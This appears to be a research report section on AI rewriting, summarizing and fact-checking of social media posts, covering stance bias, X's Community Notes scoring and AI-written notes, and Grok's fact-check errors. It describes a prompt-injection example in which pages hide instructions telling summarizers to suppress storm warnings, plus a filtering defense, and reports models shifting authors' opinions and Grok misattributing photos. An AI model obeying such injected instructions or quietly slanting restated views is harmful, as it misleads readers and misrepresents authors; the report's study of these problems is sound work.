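In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (May 2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues had nine models improve people's Twitter posts, or draft posts from sentences people had written online, on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Classifiers then scored each original and each new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers took the difference as the model's bias.

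When Gemma 3, a small Google model, rewrote the Twitter posts, it shifted them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them toward "against". The other models behaved similarly, with a few exceptions. The main analysis includes only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the issue, so these shifts are changes in strength that an author could easily miss. The stance in a model's answers to direct questions predicted the direction of its bias only moderately well. On atheism, those answers were favourable, but the models' rewrites still tended to make posts more hostile to it.

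Rewording and summarizing a post are different tasks, but both require a model to restate an opinion without changing it. People can reject a reworded version of their post before publishing it, but they may never see a summary of the post.

The researchers also modelled how small shifts might add up when many people use such a tool. In the model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, with weight λ, and the AI-edited opinions of the people she follows. The AI moves each opinion, x, part of the way toward a point ν, changing it to mx + (1 − m)ν. If λ is the same for everyone and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the AI's one-off shift multiplied by (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)). For example, the multiplier is about 1.9 when λ is 0.3 and m is 0.9.

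In simulations that used a real Twitter network and assumed 60% of users adopted the tool, the shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. This result comes from a mathematical model of opinion, and nobody has observed such a change in real users. But it shows why a bias too small to notice in any one post could matter on a platform that rewords or summarizes millions of them.

### Explanations of posts about abortion

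Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited "Explain this post", the feature on X in which Grok adds context to a user's post. They ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through X's published instructions for the feature, five times each, and collected 1,170 one-sentence statements. Grok supported the post's stance in 35% of its statements about pro-choice posts and in most of its statements about pro-life posts. It opposed the stance in 10% and 4% of statements, respectively. After adjusting for repeated measurements, they estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

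The researchers repeated the test on the same posts, leaving out one of X's four guidelines at a time. Without the guideline that told Grok to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant. ("Based" is slang for saying what you think regardless of who disapproves.) Removing any other guideline did not have this effect, so most of the slant seems to come from that one guideline from X rather than from the pro-life posts in this small sample being easier to support with facts.

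The audit reproduced the feature through xAI's API and covers only one topic and one version of Grok. It also measures the slant of the added context, which can support a post's stance without misreporting the post. Still, it is the most direct evidence in this report of a platform feature treating people who post opposing views differently.

### Irony, hedges and minority views

In these studies, Gemini's use of the Radio France sketch and Grok's story about Klay Thompson show that models can take a joke literally, but none of the studies measures how often models miss irony.

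The evidence on dropped hedges comes from news. In the browser study, 37 of the 880 human-checked sentences overstated or overinterpreted the article, and others strengthened its wording. One article reported that Trump "has made few attempts" to reconcile with his rival Nikki Haley, but the summary said he had not tried. Xia and colleagues also examined articles whose summaries were more fearful or negative than the original in all three browsers. This usually happened because the summary kept a criticism or threat but dropped the qualifications around it. An MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend" checks and quoted both sides, while summaries opened by saying the checks were almost certainly not going to happen. Posts are shorter than articles, so their qualifications may be even more likely to be dropped.

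Summaries of many comments could have all these problems at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that models served self-described minorities less well, but it used opinions that researchers had collected for the purpose. Real comment sections are messier, with replies, quotations, jokes and people who post ten times. Short summaries also have little room for minority views. If a tenth of the commenters disagree with the rest, a five-sentence summary that divides its space in proportion gives them half a sentence.

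Summaries of comments are also likely to attribute statements to the wrong people. Xia and colleagues found that attribution errors often arose when a summary merged speakers, so that "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y". Comment summaries are designed to merge speakers, possibly hundreds of them.

### How reliable automated stance judges are

Many of these results depend on software that classifies the stance a text expresses. *Whose Side Are You On?*, a November benchmark by Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), estimates how often such software is right. The researchers had language models react to politicians' posts on X by replying or by quoting the post with a comment. A larger version of Gemma 3 then labelled each reaction as supportive of the post, opposed to it, neutral or uncertain. Two people checked a sample of the labels, and a third resolved their disagreements.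 The labels were correct for 31 of 35 replies (89%) and 28 of 35 quote comments (80%).

With a sample of 35, the judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 95% on replies and from 64% to 90% on quote comments (95% Wilson intervals). The people checking could also see the judge's label, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

Ordinary posts are probably harder to judge than the reactions in this test, which were written by language models instructed to identify a post's stance and respond to it. Before that, the researchers had removed reposts, posts with links and posts that mentioned other accounts, which together made up more than half of the 108,125 posts they collected. A repost might express agreement or contempt, and a link or a mention may point to context that the model lacks. A platform that summarizes everything its users write has to handle these harder posts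 too.

A judge with an error rate of 10% or 20% can still be useful. If the errors fall evenly on both sides, they mostly add noise, and a large study can still detect a real difference. A judge that misreads one side more often than the other is more dangerous, because its results will show a slant that isn't there. Phrasing can also affect a judge's labels. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) presents a method of rewriting posts to flip a stance classifier's label while preserving their meaning.

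Some of the shift measured in the study of reworded posts might therefore reflect smoother prose rather than a changed opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested their measure by giving the models ideological instructions. The scores moved in the expected directions, so the measure does track opinion to some extent. But a stance judge can't replace reading the post when a single summary is disputed.

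### Writing text to steer a summary

The errors described so far come from the model, but people who write the sources can also cause errors deliberately. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, point out that a manipulative page takes up only one slot in a traditional list of search results but can affect the whole text of a summary that draws on several sources. In their example, a user asks what to do in Paris today. Three pages warn of severe weather and advise staying indoors, while two promote a new outdoor amusement park and contain instructions telling any language model to highlight the park and suppress other information. Hiding instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection, and a summarizer that follows them may send the user out into the storm. Sources can also mislead a summarizer without hidden instructions,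 through confident falsehoods or self-serving framing.

Researchers from Google and Harvard propose a method called Truthful Text Summarization that filters the sources before writing the final summary. To test a page, the system drafts a summary from the other pages and splits it into claims, so the page's own content does not affect which claims it is tested on. A model then records whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or takes no position.

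A page scores higher for agreeing with the others claim by claim, but not for agreement that would arise anyway. The score is how often two pages take the same stance on the same claim, minus how often their stances match on two different claims. Suppose half the claims are true and two careful pages judge all of them correctly. They agree every time on the same claim and about half the time on different ones, so the score is 0.5. A page that contradicts every claim agrees with a careful page half the time in both comparisons, so it scores zero.

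More generally, the expected score for two pages is 2π(1 − π)α₁α₂η₁η₂, where π is the share of claims that are true, α is how often a page takes a position, and η is how closely its positions match the truth. As long as the other pages are informative on average, whoever writes a page maximizes its expected score by checking the facts and reporting them honestly. The system drops pages that score below a threshold and writes the summary from the rest, so it rewards honesty with inclusion in the summary instead of paying the sources.

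In one experiment, each question came with seven documents. Five had the right answer, one had a plausible wrong answer and one contained a prompt injection. Ordinary summaries by a small Google model correctly answered 25.1% of a set of real Google queries. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised this to 38.6%, and a new method raised it to 72.3%. On a second set of questions, the new method raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.1%. It costs about seven cents a query, which is a lot for a search engine, but the researchers suggest running it on a sample of queries to build up reputations for sources.

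The method suits factual questions better than contested posts because it assumes that each claim is true or false and that sources make mistakes independently. People arguing about a bike lane may disagree without any of them being wrong, and a filter that favours agreement could remove minority views, which comment summaries already tend to lose. If hundreds of users repost the same story, as fans did with the joke about Klay Thompson's bricks, their mistakes are not independent, but the score still counts their agreement as corroboration.

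## Community Notes and notes written by AI

X's Community Notes also publishes text based on agreement, but it mainly counts agreement between people who usually disagree. X shows a contributor's note to everyone, beneath the post, only if such raters find it helpful. Language models began writing notes in September 2025, and by June 2026 X's own software was writing more than half of the notes X displayed.

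### How a note comes to be shown

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first a note needed support from only a majority of its raters, who could all come from one political side. The company changed the rule in March 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the company told users that a note now had to win over "enough people from different points of view". Researchers call this approach bridging.

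New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They can write their own once their rating score reaches 5, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). Ordinary users can request a note on a post, and if enough of them do, X alerts the contributors with the best writing records.

A contributor who writes a note must also classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. Only notes that classify a post as potentially misleading can appear beneath it, as Wack and Warren (2026) point out in *Fact-check?*. X shows notes defending a post to other raters as background but never displays them publicly.

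Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see the note at that stage. Most notes never leave this status. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (September 2026) that a note generally needs at least ten ratings before X will show it publicly. In June, 54% of the notes still waiting had fewer than ten. All six authors belong to the Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, the Musk company that runs the system, so they are describing their own product.

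### The scoring formula

Contributors can rate a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm looks for the values that best reproduce everyone's ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The general mean, μ, reflects how favourable ratings are overall, and the rater term, iᵤ, reflects how generous a particular rater is. The viewpoint values fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single line. The algorithm calculates these positions from the ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right, and puts people who rate the same notes alike close together. The product of the two values is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the line's midpoint, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

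The note term, iₙ, is the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain how the algorithm favours viewpoint as an explanation. It minimizes the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values, and it penalizes the note term (0.15 times its square) five times as heavily as a viewpoint value (0.03 times its square). As a result, a note gets little credit for popularity that can be attributed to politics.

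X shows a note only if its score reaches at least 0.4. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* confirmed that figure in October 2025. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists several other requirements in the current software, including a viewpoint value between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

In an invented example, the same ten people rate two notes. Eight of them usually side with the left (fᵤ = −1) and two with the right (fᵤ = +1). The general mean is 0.3, and all ten are equally generous (iᵤ = 0).

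| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Viewpoint value (fₙ) | −0.50 | 0.12 |
| Helpfulness score (iₙ) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Reaches 0.4 | No | Yes |

Both notes would have passed under majority rule. With raters at only two points, the score is roughly the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the general mean. Note A's averages are 1 and 0, so its score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Note B's are 0.75 and 1, so its score is 0.875 − 0.3 = 0.575, which the penalty lowers to 0.56. Adding a hundred left-side raters who liked Note A would leave its score at about 0.2, because the left's average is already at the maximum. Real raters are spread along the line, and the algorithm estimates their positions at the same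 time as the notes' scores.

The single line on which X places raters may not capture all of their disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, largely separate from the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two conservatives who differ over whether to believe a health agency may sit at the same point on X's line, so their agreement counts for little. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that were most neutral on the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The researchers acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

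A note that reaches helpful status can still disappear, because X keeps recalculating its score as ratings come in. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024, and 30.2% of them later lost that status. Once a note became public, contributors who shared its writer's views tended to support it more, while those with opposing views increasingly rated it unhelpful.

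### Notes submitted through X's interface

Since September 2025, developers have been able to connect their own software to Community Notes. X's interface supplies posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or through other signals, such as asking Grok whether a post is true. The developer's program chooses a post, writes a note and submits it. The note can be up to 280 characters long and must link to a source. The program must also classify the post in the same way human writers do.

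A new program has to pass three checks on its 50 latest drafts before contributors see any of its notes. At least 95% of the drafts must have working links, and at least 98% must get past a filter for harassment and abuse. A model trained on past ratings also has to predict that enough of the drafts will seem helpful because they address the post's claims without adding opinion. After that, X sets the program's daily limit by its hit rate, which is the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. The limit is 50 notes a day at a hit rate of 10% and 500 at 20%. Contributors rate AI notes alongside human ones, and the rating form labels the AI notes in purple text.

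X is the biggest user of this interface. According to Miller and colleagues, its program, the Community Writer, has to pass the same checks as outsiders' programs and gets no private access. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while receiving 22% of contributors' ratings.

The Community Writer drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on what contributors have found helpful in the past. Other models predict which posts are likely to earn a note and reject weak drafts. Another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem bound to fail. That saves contributors' time, but it also means that few of the program's notes last long enough to be formally rated unhelpful, so its low rejection rate is not good evidence of quality. (Miller and colleagues count deleted notes together with rejected ones in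 their own comparison.)

### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026 X launched a second way to produce notes with AI, in which its own system drafts a note and contributors help revise it. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reported that Grok would write the drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process.

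The process begins when a contributor with a strong writing record flags a post. X's system gathers the post, the comments under it, any images or video and any existing notes, and Grok drafts a note from this material. Automated checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or seem inaccurate. The system stops after ten failed attempts.

Contributors then rate the draft and can type in suggestions. The usual scoring begins after five ratings. The system assesses whether the story has changed, which suggestions to adopt and whether a new version would differ enough to be worth publishing. It readily replaces a note that contributors have rated unhelpful but replaces one they have rated helpful only for a strong reason. Each new version counts as a separate note and needs its own ratings. After two weeks without a change, X locks the note's status.

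De and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the suggestions and found that 40.1% challenged a claim in the note. Another 21.4% commented on policy, often to say that the post didn't need a note, and 4.8% objected to AI writing notes at all, including one that read "Stop doing AI notes." Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticized a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a personal opinion.

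Contributors can therefore get a source or a fact changed, but they never edit the text themselves. Grok writes every version.

| Kind of note | Who picks the post | Who writes the words |
|---|---|---|
| Human note | A contributor | The same contributor |
| Outside developer's AI note | The developer's program, from posts that users have flagged | The model the developer has chosen |
| Community Writer note | X's program, from the same flagged posts | Grok |
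| Collaborative Note | An experienced contributor | Grok, with suggestions from contributors |

In all four cases contributors' ratings decide whether the public sees the note.

Feedback seems to improve Collaborative Notes. On average, the final version of a note had a higher helpfulness score than the first, and notes with more versions improved more. But only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same months. Each version counts as a separate note, so replaced drafts may lower the 1.8% figure.

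A shortage of raters is probably the bigger problem. Collaborative Notes had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and a note generally needs ten before it can be shown. Only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version of a note came back to rate the second. Those who take part are also unusually active and polarized, which makes cross-party agreement harder.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

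Across the whole platform, X is more likely to show AI notes than human notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes.

Part of this gap comes from X's rules. Every AI note classified its post as misleading, but 17.6% of the human notes did not, so X could not have shown them. Excluding those notes raises the human rate to about 10.9%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write on any post, including one that few contributors will see.

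A fairer test compares AI and human notes on the same posts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field evaluation first released in April, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to research each post and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and what to put in it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

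This time contributors rated more of the human notes helpful enough to show, 18.02% against 13.07% of the AI notes. But the average helpfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.25 for AI notes and 0.24 for human ones, and contributors formally rated only 1.12% of the AI notes unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of the human notes. The AI notes' scores were probably less spread out than the human notes' scores.

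Timing makes the display rates hard to interpret. The program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could start at once. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. Earlier notes get more attention, and the human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. This difference matters because the penalty in the scoring formula affects notes with few ratings most. When Li and Bakker compared notes written at about the same time, they found no evidence that the AI notes attracted fewer ratings.

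The researchers used two methods to reduce the effect of timing. In one, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. AI notes also passed the threshold slightly more often in this smaller sample, but the difference could be due to chance.

The other method used 108,169 individual ratings. In one version of the model, the estimated advantage of AI notes on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes got more positive ratings across the political spectrum, which is consistent with the averages, although the difference among right-leaning raters was very small.

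When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two notes tied in 71.0% of comparisons. The AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%.

None of these academic researchers lists X as an employer. Li and Bakker are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and De and colleagues are at the University of Washington. However, Li, Bakker, De and Martin Saveski, who also worked on the study of feedback, wrote an earlier paper on AI and Community Notes with three members of X's team. X publishes the notes and ratings used in all this research, so others can check the results.

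### How much AI adds to coverage

X's team argues that AI writers reach posts that people miss. Of the posts with a displayed note in June 2026, 42% had only AI proposals, 30% had only human proposals, and 28% had both. Miller and colleagues infer that where there was only an AI note, contributors didn't write another because they were satisfied with it.

Some people may not have written a note because a reasonable one was already waiting for ratings. Where the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed a note, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time. The 42% therefore does not show how many posts would have had no note without AI.

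The overall numbers are better evidence that AI has added something. X showed 86.0% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, before the first AI writer arrived. Purnell found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, so AI was not visibly displacing them. But at that point AI wrote only about an eighth of all notes, and by June the Community Writer alone was writing 41%.

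Collaborative Notes mostly cover different posts. De and colleagues found that 76.5% of the posts with one had no other human or AI note.

Even with help from AI, notes reach a small part of X. The largest selection of posts that X offers to AI writers accounts for 8.1% of daily views, and early in 2026 Wack and Warren found displayed notes on only 3.3% of the posts that users had asked Grok to check. Adding writers does not solve a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X publishes 7.76% of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.85% of notes globally, but that the Greek rate would reach 11.68% if Greek notes received as many ratings as others do.

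### What approval from both sides shows

When people who usually disagree find the same note helpful, it is probably useful and unlikely to be crude propaganda. Many displayed notes are also accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them were entirely accurate. But an accurate note can still misrepresent the person it corrects.

Suppose a woman posts, "I wonder whether the new bridge made the flooding worse." A note beneath her post reads, "The bridge did not cause the flood. City engineers traced it to a blocked drain," and links to the engineers' report. Every sentence in the note is true, and raters on the left and right may well find it helpful. But although the note doesn't mention her, readers will come away thinking that she blamed the bridge, when she only asked about it.

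Raters have no obvious way to report that a note misrepresents a post. They can tick reasons for their rating, and Li and Bakker list the ones that contributors chose. The favourable reasons include good sources, clear writing and unbiased language, and the unfavourable ones include errors, missing key points and speculation. None concerns whether the note represents the post fairly. The closest is that the note "addresses the claim", but a rater could tick that for a note that rebuts a claim the post's author never made.

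The raters' complaints suggest that AI writers misread people's posts. "Note not needed" made up 36.6% of the complaints about AI notes and 25.7% of those about human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker found that AI notes often drew this complaint when their program took a joke, satire or a personal opinion as a misleading claim. They had tried to prevent this by giving the program information about the post's author and how the audience had reacted. Raters may also tick "not needed" for a post that is too trivial to correct, so the figures do not measure misreading directly.

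AI notes can also represent an author correctly by explaining that a post is a joke. Purnell searched for notes that mentioned satire or jokes and found that X showed 25.9% of those written by AI and 6.6% of those written by people. Some of these notes probably told confused readers what the post's author had meant.

Bridging offers post authors some protection. If a note twists a conservative's words, conservative raters are the most likely to object, and the note is unlikely to pass without their support. But raters who share the author's politics may still not know what she meant. They may not have read the thread she was replying to, and the people who understand a football joke or a post about a local flood may not form a political camp at all.

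The protection may also weaken as AI writers are trained on raters' preferences. X trains one version of Grok on notes that people found helpful and uses another model to predict which drafts will pass. Since nobody asks raters to check how a note represents the post, this training does little to reward accurate representation. A model could become very good at writing sourced, neutral notes that both parties approve of and still attribute a stronger claim to the author than the post makes.

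### When a post author disputes a note

X tells post authors who disagree with a note that they can "request additional review". On its help page, X does not promise to rule on whether the note is fair, and it says its teams cannot edit notes. Anyone can report a note that breaks X's rules, but a polite note that misstates a post may not break any.

The same page states that notes "do not represent X's viewpoint". That was easier to accept when contributors wrote all the notes. Meta has opened its own version to contributors in the United States and is testing it in 16 Latin American countries. Meta's *Community Notes* makes a stronger promise, that the company "does not decide what gets rated or written". X still leaves the rating to contributors, but its own models now write most of the notes that pass, which may affect whether the law treats the text as X's own.

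An author's supporters can also write a note arguing that the post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, but X could not display any of them. Such a note can at most persuade other raters to vote against the critical note.

Authors with large followings can also ask their followers to rate a note unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, but researchers found at least twenty other such requests from the same account and one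 other channel.

Chuai and colleagues found that notes on posts by influential users were more likely to disappear than notes on other people's posts. Organized voting could be one reason, though popular posts also attract more raters of every kind. Users with few followers have no comparable way to get a note removed, even when their complaint about it is fair.

None of these studies measures how often post authors ask for a review or how often they succeed. This would not be easy to find out from X's public data, which identify each note and the post it is attached to, but not the post's author (*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, 2026).

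## AI answers to users' questions about a post

X users who don't want to wait for a Community Note can ask Grok about a post, and an answer usually appears beneath their question within minutes. Anyone reading the thread can see the answer, and contributors don't rate it before it appears.

### Explanations, context and verdicts

An answer can explain what a post means, add context, or give a verdict on whether the post is true. Each can misstate what the author expressed. Suppose a father photographs a pharmacy shelf and writes, "No children's ibuprofen again. I bet they're shipping it all abroad." The explanation "He accuses drug companies of exporting the country's supply" presents a grumble as a serious allegation. The added context "The health ministry reports no national shortage" may be accurate, but it implies that he reported one. The verdict "False, supplies are normal" rejects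 a claim about the whole country, but he described only one shelf.

Even a verdict, which is about the world and not about the father, can misrepresent him. A user who asks "is this true?" hasn't identified a claim, so the model has to pick one, and its verdict rests on an unstated summary of the post. Wack and Warren used Perplexity, a rival AI search service, to judge only the central claim of posts that Grok had already assessed. Perplexity reached a clear judgment on 167 posts to which Grok had given a mixed verdict, and found the central claim accurate in 100 of them.

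Notes can differ from Grok for the same reason. Some posts that Grok judged true also had a displayed note, and 37.4% of those notes did not dispute the central claim, according to another model's labels. Their writers objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a detail, and one acknowledged that "the core story is true". Grok and the raters may both have been right, but readers saw Grok confirm a post that also carried a critical note.

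An AI answer can also judge the person who shared a post, as well as the post itself. In 2025 a user asked Grok whether a photo of a girl in Gaza dated from 2014 and whether the account that posted it was propagandist. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* quotes the reply, which wrongly placed the girl in Iraq and supported the user's suggestion of propaganda, saying that the post "spreads misinformation, aligning with propaganda tactics, though intent is unclear".

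### What people ask

Users ask Grok for a verdict in only a minority of their questions. In the sample from spring 2025 that Bobek and colleagues studied, users most often asked for general information, such as who was in a picture (36.6%). In another 12.5%, they asked Grok to take part in a debate, for instance by deciding who was right. About 80% of the prompts were replies in existing threads, and 38% of the exchanges concerned politics.

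Some questions users ask about a post have no factual answer. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. They found that users often treated it as a referee in political disputes. One user asked which of three Nigerian politicians a voter should choose on competence and credibility, and Grok picked Peter Obi.

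Not all the questions are sincere. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests in their sample, and it labeled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted. A post's author may therefore face an answer that an opponent requested in the hope that Grok would publicly contradict the post.

### Grok and Community Notes on the same posts

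Wack and Warren's October 2026 study covers 29,294 posts that users asked Grok to check in January and February. Of these, 84.4% had no Community Note, not even one awaiting ratings. The researchers recovered 30,390 answers from Grok, about thirty times the number of posts with a displayed note. The ratio is high partly because the study included only posts that users had asked Grok about.

Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them true. That share falls to 40.0% if the total includes posts that received a mixed answer or no substantive answer.

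Bobek and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier. Contributors wrote 8,018 notes on the 69,157 posts in that study, but the notes were concentrated on 4.9% of the posts. Raters found only 18.8% of the notes helpful. The first helpful note took a median of 21 hours to appear, and in 85.7% of cases somebody had already asked Grok about the post by then.

| | Answer from Grok | Community Note |
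|---|---|---|
| Speed (early 2026) | Median of 59 seconds after the question | Median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok |
| Coverage (early 2026) | At least 83% of the questions | 3.3% of the questioned posts |
| Review before display | None | Ratings from contributors who usually disagree |
| Position | A reply somewhere in the thread | Directly beneath the post |
| Author's options | Reply, or ask Grok again | Request additional review |

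Bobek and colleagues found that the median answer had 44 views and no likes, so hardly anyone saw it but the person who asked. Thirty answers therefore do not necessarily reach more people than one note. A few answers spread much further. In the threads that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes, though they drew fewer likes and far fewer responses than people's replies in the same conversations.

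Once a note is displayed, it reaches everyone who sees the post, but many readers will have already left. *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported in July that X was working on notifications for people who had liked, reposted or replied to a post before it received a note. People who had read a wrong answer from Grok would get no similar notification.

### Why notes never confirm a post

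Many of the posts that users doubt appear to be accurate, but readers cannot learn this from a Community Note. In March 2022, Twitter (now X) stopped giving a status to notes that defend a post, after finding that raters often marked them as unnecessary. It resumed giving them statuses later that year, but they still cannot receive the status "helpful".

Wack and Warren traced the exclusion to a setting in X's published code. The two rules that can make a note publicly visible apply only to notes that call a post misleading, while the three rules that reject notes apply to all notes.

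X's original reason for this looks weak. In 2022, raters ticked "not needed" in 11.2% of their unhelpful ratings of notes defending posts, but in 49.4% of their unhelpful ratings of critical notes. On the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 60.6% of the ratings of defending notes were favourable, compared with 50.0% for critical ones. (Across all of Community Notes since 2023, the defending notes did slightly worse.)

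A better argument for caution is that a label confirming a post could make readers trust something accurate but misleading in context. X says in its documentation that it plans to make "helpful" status available to these notes. Until it does, an author wrongly accused of posting a fake can get public confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes.

### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

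That confirmation is useful only if Grok is reliable. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), released in February, examined more than 1.6 million English-language requests on X for Grok or Perplexity's bot to fact-check something, and compared a sample of the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. A September revision used a larger sample, and Wack and Warren report its results.

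| Date of answers | Model | Compared with | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–September 2025 | Grok on X | Human fact-checkers | 100 posts | 54.5%; fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time |
| 2025 | Grok-3 | Three human fact-checkers | 188 posts | 57.9%; fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time |
| January–February 2026 | Grok on X | Perplexity's Sonar model | 355 true or false verdicts | 84.2% of "true" verdicts and 79.8% of "false" ones |

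Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, but it was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed. The fact-checkers, who could rate a post true, false or uncertain, agreed with one another only 1.4 percentage points more often. With only 188 posts, that gap could easily be due to chance. In the February paper, versions of Grok that developers can use directly also came close to the human rate, but the bot on X did not.

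Agreement rates also count every disagreement equally. Choosing "uncertain" when a colleague chose "true" lowers a fact-checker's rate as much as calling a real photograph fake lowers Grok's. Two judges with the same rate may therefore make very different mistakes.

The comparison with Perplexity looks better partly because it leaves out the cases that either model found unclear. With those cases included, Renault and colleagues found that the two bots on X agreed on 52.6% of the posts and directly contradicted each other on 13.6%. Agreement also doesn't establish that a verdict is correct, since two models can be wrong in the same way.

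Grok-3 dates from early 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the version answering questions now. More recent evidence consists mostly of individual failures, many of them about pictures. In March 2026, Grok confirmed a false caption that placed a video of a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv. It also told users that a genuine photo of the fire was AI-generated, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). In September, Grok repeatedly said that an altered photo of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping was real, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

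Only about 5% of the questions in Wack and Warren's sample were about whether an image or video was authentic. Grok's failures on such questions probably make it look worse than it is on ordinary claims, but they can seriously harm a post's author.

### What an author can do about a wrong answer

In August 2025 Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament, posted a photograph of a starving girl in Gaza. When users asked Grok where it came from, Grok wrongly identified it as a photo taken in Yemen nearly seven years earlier. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that an AFP photographer had taken it recently in Gaza, but that Grok's answer spread widely and people accused Caron of disinformation. Caron publicly called Grok a "dangerous tool for misinformation", and Brussels Signal's *French MP slams Musk's AI Grok for 'spreading fake news'* (2025) covered his complaint. Most people who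 post on X could not expect a newspaper to cover theirs.

The US senator Bernie Sanders had a similar experience with a post about Gaza. A user asked only what year the photos in it were from, and Grok wrongly answered that they showed Yemen in 2016. The answer didn't mention Sanders, but it implied that he had presented old pictures as new. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) found large numbers of users repeating Grok's answer on his post.

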